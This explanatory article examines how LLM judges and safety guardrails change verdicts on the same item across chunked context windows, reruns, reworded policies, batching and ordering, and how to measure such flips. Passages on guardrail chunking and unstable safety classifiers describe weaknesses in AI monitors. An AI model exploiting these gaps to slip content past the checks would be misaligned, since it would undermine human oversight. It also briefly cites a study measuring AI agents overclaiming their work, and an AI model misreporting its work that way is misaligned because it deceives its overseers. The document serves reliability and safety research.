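# When a model judges the same item differently across separate context windows

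## How one item comes to be judged more than once, and how disagreement is measured

Companies and researchers use large language models to judge text as well as to write it. A model may label a post hateful or harmless, choose the better of two answers, decide which parts of a long report belong in its summary, or report a bug in code. The item is what the model judges, and the verdict is the label or score it gives. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, or a safety classifier or guardrail when the possible verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe".

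The model bases each verdict on its context window, which is all the text it reads in one call, including the instructions, the item, and any other text the software adds. Nothing carries over to the next call unless the software copies it there. Because a window has a maximum size, engineers often split long material into chunks and send each chunk in a separate call. The same item may then reach the model several times with different text around it, and the verdicts may differ. A flip is a change of verdict on an unchanged item.

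Even with larger context windows, some inputs still have to be split. *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes a system that answers questions over large document collections. The system packs summaries into batches of up to 750,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and needs a procedure for when the summaries don't fit into one batch.

### Three pipelines

A standard way to handle a long document is map-reduce, named after a method that the computer scientists Dean and Ghemawat devised for processing large data sets. As *ToM* (2025) recounts, a map step turns pieces of the data into intermediate results, a reduce step aggregates them, and developers later applied the method to language models. The guide *How to summarize text through parallelization*, from the makers of the popular programming toolkit LangChain, describes the basic version for summaries. The software splits the text into sub-documents,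 the model summarizes each one separately, and a final call combines the summaries into one.

*LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a middle stage called collapse. If the combined intermediate results are too long for the window, the software sorts them into groups that fit, has the model compress each group, and repeats this until what remains fits into one call. The map step also makes the model's judgments unusually explicit. For each chunk, the model returns the facts it extracted, its reasoning, a provisional answer and a confidence score out of five. If it finds nothing relevant, it says so instead, and the later stages ignore the chunk. An ordinary summarizer also judges what matters in each chunk, but it simply omits what it treats as unimportant, without recording that judgment.

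Microsoft's *Text Operations*, a reference page for the company's Azure moderation service, gives a limit of 10,000 characters per request. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* explains how LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to model providers, handles longer texts. LiteLLM cuts the text at word boundaries, which can easily split a sentence, and sends each chunk to the service separately. It then applies an any-flag rule, blocking the whole request if the service flags any chunk. With Azure's detector for prompt attacks, LiteLLM stops sending chunks after one is flagged, so the remaining chunks get no verdict.

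Code review supplies the third pipeline. Kaplan, in *Building a better Bugbot*, describes a tool that the company Cursor released in July 2025 to look for bugs in pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer proposes to add to a code base. The original version ran as follows:

1. The software started eight parallel passes over the diff (the list of changed lines), each with the changes in a different random order. A pass is one complete run over the material with no memory of the others.
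2. It gathered similar bug reports into one bucket.
3. It discarded bugs that only one pass had found.
4. It merged each bucket into a single description.
5. It removed unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings.
6. A validator model looked for false positives among the rest.
7. The software dropped bugs that earlier runs had already posted.

Kaplan calls the third step majority voting, but the step as described removes only bugs with a single vote, while a majority of eight passes would be five. Kaplan reports that a new order nudged the model toward different lines of reasoning, so the engineers were deliberately using the model's sensitivity to context when they shuffled. Cursor later replaced the fixed sequence with an agent that chooses which code to examine next.

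### Where the extra verdicts come from

Some pipelines judge an item twice because their windows overlap. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* documents a guardrail that checks a model's answer while the user is still receiving it. By default, the guardrail takes 200 new tokens at a time and adds the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk for continuity, so it checks tokens 151 to 200 twice. Comparing the two verdicts gives only weak evidence of consistency, because each verdict applies to a whole window. If the second window is flagged, the cause may be the 50 old tokens, the 200 new ones, or the combination. By then the user has already received the old tokens, so the flag can only stop the rest of the answer.

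Summarizers overlap their chunks too. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), which summarizes Bengali text, neighbouring chunks share three sentences, so the model decides twice whether those sentences matter. Before the reduce step, the software compares the sentences of the chunk summaries and removes near-duplicates, which leaves one copy of the shared content whether both summaries kept it or only one did. The reduce model gets much the same input in both cases and cannot distinguish agreement from disagreement.

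An item can also be judged more than once because batches are regrouped. The software in *SPD-RAG* measures how similar the summaries are, puts the closest ones together first, and fills each batch up to the token limit. A summary's neighbours therefore depend on the whole collection, and adding a single document may change them. Similarly, in a moderation queue where a model judges, say, twenty posts per call, a post's neighbours are whichever posts arrived with it.

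Some systems judge an item several times by design, as Bugbot's first version did with its eight passes, but repeated verdicts can also be a by-product of resubmission. According to *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* (Smale, Volkov and Zhao, 2026), Bugbot by default reviews the entire pull request again each time the programmer pushes a change, which can produce new flags on code it had already reviewed and approved. Users can now limit these reviews to what is new, and Bugbot skips the review when a programmer has already run it on the identical diff before opening the pull request. Both options save effort and spare the programmer some puzzling comments, but they also leave fewer chances to notice that a verdict has changed.

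In the extreme case, a pipeline cuts the text without overlap and runs once, as LiteLLM does when it moderates long texts. Every passage then sits in exactly one chunk and gets at most one verdict, so the pipeline's records cannot show whether the classifier is consistent. Some verdicts might have been different if the cuts had fallen 500 characters later. Finding out how many would require an experiment that moves the cuts or repeats the calls.

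### When a changed verdict is an error

When a verdict flips between windows, both verdicts can be reasonable, because the text around an item sometimes affects the right answer. For example, a newspaper's court report might describe a witness repeating a slur that the defendant shouted. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy allows slurs shared to condemn or report on someone else's speech if the intention is clear, but Meta may remove the content if the intention is unclear. With the whole article in the window, the slur is plainly part of a report. If a chunk begins in the middle of the testimony and includes the slur but not the courtroom setting, flagging it is defensible under the same policy. A more consistent model would still lack the context that was lost when the article was split.

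Philosophers call this the difference between using a word and mentioning it. Models can miss the difference even when the text they are given makes it clear. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) tested language models of the time on material about hate speech and found that they got the distinction wrong 12% to 16% of the time on average. Models that made this error were also significantly more likely to misclassify counterspeech, which quotes hateful language to oppose it.

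Code has the same structure. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, give the example of a function that divides by a number called num_splits, so the program crashes if the function is called with num_splits set to zero. The function looks unsafe on its own, but the crash can't happen if every caller checks the number first, and a reviewer has to see the callers to know whether they do. Risse and colleagues found that more than 90% of the functions in the most widely used data sets for this task cannot be classified as vulnerable or secure without such outside context. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, asked a recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, whether 138 functions with known vulnerabilities needed outside context. The model classified 99 of them, or 72%, as needing evidence from outside the function, and in 19% of those 99 the missing evidence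 was a caller's check. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues sampled only vulnerable functions and gave the model a summary of each confirmed defect, but both are large enough to make a reviewer who sees one function at a time unreliable.

Irrelevant context is information with no bearing on the correct verdict, such as a stranger's post in the same batch, the order in which a diff lists its files, or an encyclopedia article inserted next to a request that is harmful with or without it. If the verdict changes when only such context changes, the change is an error by definition. At least one of the two verdicts must be wrong if the item has one right verdict, and even if the item is borderline, the difference reflects something other than the item. The same is true when two runs of an identical prompt give different verdicts. When relevant context changes,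 a different verdict may correct a mistake or introduce one, and telling which requires knowing the right answer.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether surrounding text should affect a judgment. A neighbouring post may belong to the same conversation, and a file at the far end of a diff may contain a check that a function needs. Counts of flips from deployed tools therefore include both errors and justified changes in judgment, whereas an experiment can use only surrounding text that has no bearing on the item.

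### Several quantities under one name

The simplest way to check for disagreement is to repeat the identical prompt and measure how often the verdict changes, which is the rerun flip rate. Researchers compute this rate in different ways, and most of them call the result a flip rate.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict. For N runs of one item:

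minority share = 1 − (number of runs with the most common verdict) / N

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, instead compares every run with every other run and reports the share of pairs that differ, called discordant pairs:

discordant-pair rate = (number of pairs of runs with different verdicts) / (N(N − 1)/2)

This rate needs at least two runs. Both authors then average over items.

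If a judge flags an item with probability 0.86, independently on each run, then in the long run 14% of its verdicts go against the majority. This percentage is the minority share. Two runs disagree when the judge flags the item in one and clears it in the other. This can happen in either order, each with probability 0.86 × 0.14, so the discordant-pair rate is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. The discordant-pair rate is almost double the minority share when the judge rarely departs from its majority verdict, but both are 50% when the judge is equally likely to flag or clear the item.

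The chance that a rerun changes a verdict is the discordant-pair rate, not the minority share. Yagubyan reports a mean minority share of about 14% and interprets it as roughly one evaluation in seven changing on a rerun. Leaving ties aside, that share is compatible with a discordant-pair rate anywhere from 14% to 24%, depending on how the instability is spread over the questions. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers, so these flips combine rerun noise with any effect of the order.

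Another measure is the fraction of items whose verdict ever changes. Ayyagari calls it the waver fraction and warns that it grows with the number of reruns, since each run is another chance to catch a deviation.

| Measure | Formula, for an item flagged with probability p | Value at p = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Minority share | the smaller of p and 1 − p | 14% |
| Discordant-pair rate | 2p(1 − p) | 24% |
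| Chance of any disagreement in 3 runs | 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ | 36% |
| Chance of any disagreement in 10 runs | 1 − p¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰ | 78% |

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had a model judge 774 records of AI agents' work eight times each, on byte-identical input. The eight verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of the records and split for the other 8.9%. A single verdict matched the majority for its record 97.7% of the time, so only 2.3% of verdicts were in the minority. Both figures for disagreement are accurate, but the judge looks steadier if only the 2.3% is quoted.

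The number of runs also affects the minority share. With only three runs of the 0.86 item, it averages 12%, below its long-run value, because chance variation in a small sample inflates the share of the most common verdict. The discordant-pair rate averages 24% whether there are three runs or fifty, so it is better for comparing studies with different numbers of runs.

### Separating the context from the noise

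The context flip rate is how often the verdict changes when only the text around the item changes. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, use the usual form of it for safety classifiers: judge every item once in each of two conditions, and divide the number of items whose label changed by the number of all items. This looks like a direct measure of what the context does. It also contains whatever flips a plain rerun would have produced. The remedy is a subtraction, which Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, introduced for safety judges:

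excess flip rate = context flip rate − rerun flip rate

The two terms must be computed in the same way. If the new context has no effect on the 0.86 item, one verdict from the old context and one from the new will still differ 24% of the time, just as two reruns would. Subtracting the discordant-pair rate of 24% correctly gives an excess of zero. If the minority share of 14% is subtracted instead, the remaining 10 percentage points of noise would be mistaken for an effect of context.

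An analyst can also make the opposite mistake by running the original prompt three times, treating the majority verdict as a stable reference, and comparing the verdict from the new context with it. If the new context has no effect, the two verdicts for the 0.86 item differ only about 18% of the time, because a majority of three is steadier than a single run. Subtracting the 24% for discordant pairs gives an excess of −6 points, which would hide a real effect of that size. Comparing single runs with single runs avoids both problems.

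Even a correctly computed excess has a blind spot. Let p be the probability of a flag in the old context and q the probability in the new one. The context flip rate is then p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and subtracting 2p(1 − p) leaves

excess = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

If p is one half, the excess is zero no matter what the new context does. If the new context makes the judge more certain, the excess turns negative. For example, if the flag probability rises from 0.86 to 1, the context flip rate is 14% and the rerun flip rate is 24%, so the excess is −10 points. A negative excess can therefore come from sampling error or from a new context that made the judge more consistent. Removing this ambiguity requires a second set of reruns, so that the prompt is rerun in both contexts and the average of the two rerun flip rates is subtracted from the context flip rate. The difference is then (q − p)², which is zero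 only if the context has no effect on the item.

### Which way the verdicts move

Counting flips by direction gives information that the total doesn't. Two runs of an identical prompt are interchangeable, so noise alone should produce as many flips from "flagged" to "clear" as from "clear" to "flagged", and a lopsided count suggests a real influence. In the example where the flag probability rises from 0.86 to 1, the excess flip rate is negative, but every flip goes from "clear" to "flagged", which makes the influence of the context obvious. However, opposite effects on different items cancel out in directional counts. If a context makes the judge stricter on half the items and equally more lenient on the other half, the balance doesn't change, and the total number of flips is more informative.

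Direction is not the same as correctness. A move from "safe" to "unsafe" improves the verdict on a harmful item and spoils it on a harmless one. A negative flip is a flip from a correct verdict to an incorrect one, and a positive flip goes the other way, so that anyone who counts them needs to know the right answers. The two counts are tied to accuracy by simple bookkeeping:

change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / number of items

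If 8 items in 100 flip from right to wrong and another 8 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 16% of the verdicts have changed. A test that reports only accuracy in each context would not detect these changes.

When a judge is usually right, most of its flips may be negative (from correct to incorrect) because it has more correct verdicts to reverse. Suppose it judges 900 of 1,000 items correctly, and a disturbance reverses 5% of its verdicts, whether or not they were correct. This produces 45 negative flips and 5 positive ones, a negative share of 90%. The design of a test can raise that share further. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that judges' initially correct verdicts had about 1.5 times the odds of flipping under altered prompts as their initially incorrect ones. The paper attributes this largely to its test, where most of the misleading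 cues either favoured the worse of two responses or counted against the better one. Such cues can overturn only verdicts that were initially correct.

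## Running the identical prompt again

Some verdicts change even when the prompt is identical. The rerun flip rate measures how often this happens, and it is the baseline for every test of how an item's surroundings affect its verdict.

### Why an identical prompt can get a different verdict

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, so a judge that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.86 and "safe" 0.14 will answer "safe" on about one run in seven. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always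 produce the same text.

In practice, running an identical prompt again often doesn't produce the same output, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He, describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

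The differences come from rounding. Computers store the model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Horace He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time, which counts against the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

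He instead traces the variation to the server batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. These requests have separate context windows, so the model doesn't read one user's text while answering another. But the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When He used software that keeps the order fixed for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix is slower. In a test with a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because a seed controls only the randomness of sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

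Rounding differences are tiny, so they can only change a choice that was almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran texts through a small model, first alone and then in a server batch of 32. The model's top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%, and it never changed when they reran the texts alone. All 62 changes were among the 4.3% of positions where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. In a comparison on one type of chip, the coarse number format bfloat16 produced 320 changes, the finer float16 produced 45, and float32 produced none. With texts of exactly 512 tokens, the rounding differences vanished at every batch size tested, so someone who checks a judge at only one length may wrongly conclude that it is deterministic.

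A rate of 0.19% per token matters more when a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict than when it outputs a single word, because each token is another chance to diverge. If every token independently carried that risk, 43% of 300-token explanations would diverge somewhere. The text after that point can also differ, though many of these explanations would still end in the same verdict.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities directly and also found that the variation was concentrated on close calls. Numerical differences had a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Sampling and rounding are therefore both most likely to change the judgment on borderline items.

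Automatic scoring can overcount such flips. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), changing the server batch size altered 0.51% of the labels for safety behaviour, such as refusals, and 0.14% of the labels for capability. A manual review of 63 candidate flips confirmed 17. The others were scoring artifacts, such as cases where the model refused both times in different words.

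Commercial services add further causes of variation. The AI company Scale saw the results of identical evaluations shift by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. It attributes this to providers' frequent updates and to mixture of experts, a design in which the model sends each piece of text to a few specialized subnetworks. Which subnetworks it uses can depend on the other requests in the server batch. Because these day-to-day shifts combine noise with real changes to the model, they don't accurately measure how often rerunning a prompt on the same model changes its judgment.

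### Fifty trials of each comparison

Yagubyan had two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks. Each judge repeated each comparison 50 times at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for the task.

Few tasks were close to that average. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about a third of the tasks never produced a flip. But for each judge, 8 of the 29 tasks (28%) had flip rates above 20%. The highest was 56%. A rate above 50% was possible because the judges could also declare a tie, and on that task the most common of the three verdicts received only 22 of the 50 votes.

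Yagubyan drew sets of trials at random from the 50 and checked how often each set's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time, three trials 90%, and 11 trials 95%. The number needed depended on how steady the task was. For the 14 steadier tasks, three trials were enough for 95%. For the 15 tasks with flip rates of 10% or more, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 fell short of 95%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong.

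Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality, which raises the flip rate. When the judges scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so many tasks offered little basis for a stable preference. Pairs with an obvious winner would probably produce fewer flips.

Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers. Shuffling alone would give a judge that always picks the first answer a flip rate near 50%. The study has no reruns with the order held fixed, so it can't show how much of the 13.6% comes from order.

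Large flip rates also occur without either feature. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each on the same prompts, at a temperature of 0.6. On MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot conversations, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. So two runs on the same case disagreed between 26% and 39% of the time, depending on how often all three verdicts differed.

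### Studies disagree about temperature zero

At temperature zero, with ten trials per task, Yagubyan's flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical effects in OpenAI's service. If the answer order was still random, as in the main experiment, the changing order could also account for some of them. One task still had a flip rate of 50%, which a judge that always chose the first answer would produce if the order was random.

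Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, with the model version fixed. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%, depending on the benchmark. The flips were concentrated in a minority of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was about 5% overall but about 40% on items where its verdict changed at least once. In a pilot, reversing the order of the answers left the flip rate almost the same (2.86% and 2.89%).

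The largest of these comparisons, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), gives less detail about individual items. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers at temperature zero and repeated the runs for 16 of them. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, these 16 averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length before judging.

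*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) found that how much temperature zero stabilizes scores depends on the model. Five models scored answers from a real company's chatbot ten times each for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 almost eliminated the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and clearly reduced it for two GPT models. It made little difference for two Claude models, and Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores became slightly less stable.

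Lau and Ayyagari gave their judges different tasks, which may explain why Lau's result for Haiku looks incompatible with Ayyagari's 0.13%. Ayyagari's judges chose between two answers or declared a tie, and the software enforced the output format. Lau's judges gave scores between 0 and 1, so a small shift counted as variation even if it would not have changed a choice. Some also departed from the requested format, which caused software errors and some invalid scores.

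| Study | Judge | Rerun flip rate at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan (minority share) | GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 7.9% |
| Ayyagari (discordant pairs) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5–10% |
| Weng and colleagues (discordant pairs) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% |
| | GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% |
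| | GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier, by contrast, assume that a judge with sampling switched off (temperature zero) gives the same output every time. This may well have been true in their experiment, because they ran the models on their own server, where other users' requests could not change the batch. They object that temperature zero lowers accuracy, but the evidence for this is thin. Accuracy on a summary-checking benchmark fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the usual variation between single runs. Taking the majority of three sampled runs had a larger effect, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

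### A repeatable judge can still be biased

A judge that always prefers the first answer will pass any test that reruns the same prompt. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B came close to this. It had the highest repeatability of the 16 judges, at 0.992, but also the most position bias. The share of comparisons won by the first answer was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, its chance-corrected agreement with the correct answers was only 0.289 out of 1.

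Averaging repeated runs evens out the random part of a score but can't remove such a bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score student essays at least three times each. One or two calls per essay were enough to make a judge's scores dependable by the study's criterion, yet the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

Rerun tests are therefore weak evidence of how a judge reacts when its prompt changes. Yagubyan tried two wordings of the judging instructions that meant the same thing, with 20 trials of each. The majority verdict differed in 5 of 20 cases. That 25% includes noise, because some majorities would also have changed in a second set of trials with the same wording.

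### Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

Weng and colleagues separated the effect of rewording a prompt from the noise between identical runs. Their judge models labelled an AI agent's behaviour safe or unsafe, given a record of its actions and a written safety policy. The researchers then reworded the policy by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with equivalents ("must not" with "is prohibited from"), or moving the exceptions into a section at the front. All three human annotators had to agree that each new version had the same force, scope, exceptions and other key features. The judges ran at temperature zero, and the researchers reran the original prompt three times to measure the noise.

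Without subtracting the rerun flip rate, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable judge, because it changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts under typical rewordings. But it also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when the identical prompt was run again. The average excess from rewording was 1.1 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. For the other three small judges, the average excess was between 3.5 and 7.6 points and was statistically significant.

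Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on two of these judges. It flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts above the baseline, which is the paper's headline figure. Changing the sentence structure produced a higher figure for Gemini 3 Flash, 10.4%, but that judge often returned malformed output, so its figures are less certain.

The judges responded to the policy's content. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". But adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and audit dates, also changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts. That range isn't corrected for noise, but most of these changes were towards "unsafe", which noise alone would not explain.

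The effect also depends on the policy, so a judge that is stable under one policy may not be stable under another. With a second policy, the average excess ranged from 0.5% to 6.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess to the largest.

Weng and colleagues report that when rewording preserved the meaning, 18% to 43% of all flips were on clear cases, where human labels agreed under both a strict and a lenient standard. They call this range an upper bound because one rewording moved an exception to the front, which may have made it more prominent. Without that rewording, the range is 15% to 34%.

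These shares are easy to misread because they include rerun noise. Half the cases in the main sample were clear, and three of the five types of rewording preserved the meaning (the other two deliberately shifted the emphasis), so about 30% of flips would be in this category if they fell at random. The excess on clear cases alone is stronger evidence. It was 2.7 to 6.5 points for the four small judges and significant for each.

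The frontier-scale judge, GPT-5.6-sol, had no excess flips, with an average of −0.8 points. Its verdicts did depend on the policy, since switching from strict to lenient rules changed 59% of them, all in the expected direction. Weng and colleagues count the 31% of its flips that were on clear cases as a remaining failure. Those flips are errors, but random noise would produce about the same share, so the share is not evidence that the rewording caused them.

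That result could still mask a small effect if Weng and colleagues compared the reworded prompts with their reference verdict for each item, the majority of the three reruns. The subtraction would then remove too much, by up to half the rerun flip rate, or about 3 points for GPT-5.6-sol.

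## Changing the neighbours: experiments with several items in one prompt

Rewording a policy changes the instructions a judge reads. In many pipelines, the other items in the prompt change too, because the pipeline requests verdicts on a whole batch in one call.

The main reason for batching is cost. Every call repeats the instructions and any worked examples, which are often much longer than the item. Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), in *Batch Prompting*, used 12 worked examples per call. If an example is about as long as a question, a call with one question contains 13 units of text, while a call with six contains 18, or 3 per question. They measured savings of up to a factor of five. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, calculate that labelling 100,000 texts on four questions takes 400,000 calls if each covers one text and one question, but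 4,000 if each covers 25 texts and all four questions.

Some designers put several items in one prompt because they want the neighbours to influence the verdict. In *You're Hired* (2026), a model interviewed ten candidate models and scored each one separately. All ten received 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers visibly differed in quality. The researchers then showed the interviewer up to ten transcripts side by side and told it to differentiate between them. Neighbours are relevant when the task is to rank, since a candidate's place depends on the others, but not when the scale has fixed definitions and each item has its own right answer.

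Good neighbours can lower an item's score and bad ones can raise it, an effect called contrast. In assimilation, the score moves towards the neighbours, so good ones raise it. The model may also react to its own earlier verdicts. As Feng, Hong and Zhang (2024) explain in *Auto-Demo Prompting*, a model writes its answers one after another, so earlier answers become context for later ones. When the model reaches the tenth verdict in a batch, its context window holds all the items and its first nine verdicts.

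### Threshold priming

In 2013 Scholer and colleagues reported that people who first assessed irrelevant documents gave higher relevance scores to the documents that followed. In this effect, called threshold priming, the early documents set the standard for the later ones. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models show the same effect.

Their material was a public collection of passages that human assessors had graded for relevance to a search query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (contains the exact answer). They chose ten queries, such as how long a flea's life cycle is, and ran 20 trials on each:

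1. They drew four or eight test passages at random from those with a grade of 2.
2. They drew four or eight passages with a grade of 3, and the same number with a grade of 0.
3. They built two batches. One began with the highly relevant passages and the other with the irrelevant ones, and both ended with the same test passages.
4. A model scored every passage in both batches from 0 to 3, at temperature zero.
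5. They compared the test passages' average scores in the two batches.

The table shows how much higher the test passages scored after irrelevant passages than after highly relevant ones, averaged over the ten queries. A positive number indicates contrast.

| Judge | 4 passages, then 4 test passages | 4, then 8 | 8, then 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
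| Llama-2-13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

Three of the four models showed contrast in every setting. In the largest batches, GPT-4o gave the test passages an average of 2.06 after irrelevant passages and 1.29 after highly relevant ones. A score can move by at most three levels, so a gap of 0.77 means at least a quarter of the scores changed. On the flea query, GPT-3.5's average was 1.84 after irrelevant passages and 0.61 after highly relevant ones.

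For Llama-2-70B, the effect disappeared in the middle setting and reversed in the largest batches. The average reversal is tiny and barely significant (p = 0.049), but gaps on single queries were as large as 0.43 and mostly cancelled out. In those batches, the model scored the test passages significantly higher after good neighbours on five queries and significantly lower on two.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the reversal may resemble anchoring, in which a high first score pulls the next one up, but they did not test this. The model both read the neighbouring passages and scored them, so the experiment measured only the net effect of any contrast with the passages and any pull from their scores.

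The experiment also never had the model judge the test passages alone. It shows that good and bad neighbours affect the score differently, but not whether good ones lower it, bad ones raise it, or both.

In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama 3 models and GPT-3.5 on 49 queries and looked for a remedy. Psychologists have linked some personality traits to weaker priming in people, so the researchers told the judge to imitate a personality. They wrote ten instructions, for high and low levels of each "Big Five" trait, and compared each instruction with a plain prompt in eight setups that varied the batch size and the grade of the test passages.

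In the paper, a low-neuroticism personality narrowed the gap in six of eight setups for each model. A high-agreeableness personality narrowed it in all eight for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5.

These counts are weak evidence for the remedy. An instruction with no effect would win about half the time by chance, and the ten personalities together won 136 of 240 comparisons, or 57%. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the gaps, so some of the wins may be negligible, and it doesn't establish how strong priming is in Llama 3. The researchers also didn't measure accuracy, which a smaller gap doesn't guarantee, since a judge that gave every passage the same score would have no gap.

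### Batch size and order

Adding neighbours to a prompt can change a model's verdicts, whatever the quality of those neighbours. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, accuracy usually fell as batches grew, and it dropped markedly at six questions on four of five data sets. Grouping similar questions didn't help, possibly because early mistakes spread to later answers.

Feng and colleagues told the model to repeat each question before answering it, so that each question and its answer could serve as a worked example for the next. With batches of 16, GPT-4o solved 95.7% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 95.3% when given them one at a time. This small difference suggests that batching did little harm.

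Many newer models stay accurate in larger batches. Pipal and colleagues had eight models label 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. Six lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy in batches of up to 100. Two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, and much of their output was malformed. Several models sorted tweets by topic more accurately in larger batches, perhaps because the other tweets helped clarify the boundaries between categories.

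How many items a prompt can hold before accuracy falls depends on the task and the model. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), accuracy stayed roughly steady in batches of fewer than 16 news items or 8 maths problems. It dropped sharply in much larger batches, most of all for the smallest of the three models.

Accuracy can stay stable even when judgments of individual items flip. Pipal and colleagues ran each condition once, with the tweets in one fixed order, and reported accuracy rather than flips. Their result supports batching for someone who needs reliable totals, but is less reassuring for someone whose own post is in the batch.

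Batch size can also change how strict a model is. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tested grammar correction in batches of 1 to 120 sentences. As the batches grew, all four models changed less of the text. A larger share of their corrections were right, but they missed more errors. Larger batches work better when the neighbours are relevant. In *SCBO* (2026), which uses models to predict answers to social surveys, batches of related questions did better than single questions at every size tested, and moderate batches did best.

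Reordering the same items in a batch can also change the results. Lin and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Feng and colleagues, found this effect and proposed taking a majority vote over several orders. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested the effect of order on 15 recent models. Each model read the same 2,000 short texts in seven different orders and had to name the more common of two labels, which applied to 1,100 of the texts. A model that misjudged one text in ten at random would name the wrong label about once in a billion attempts.

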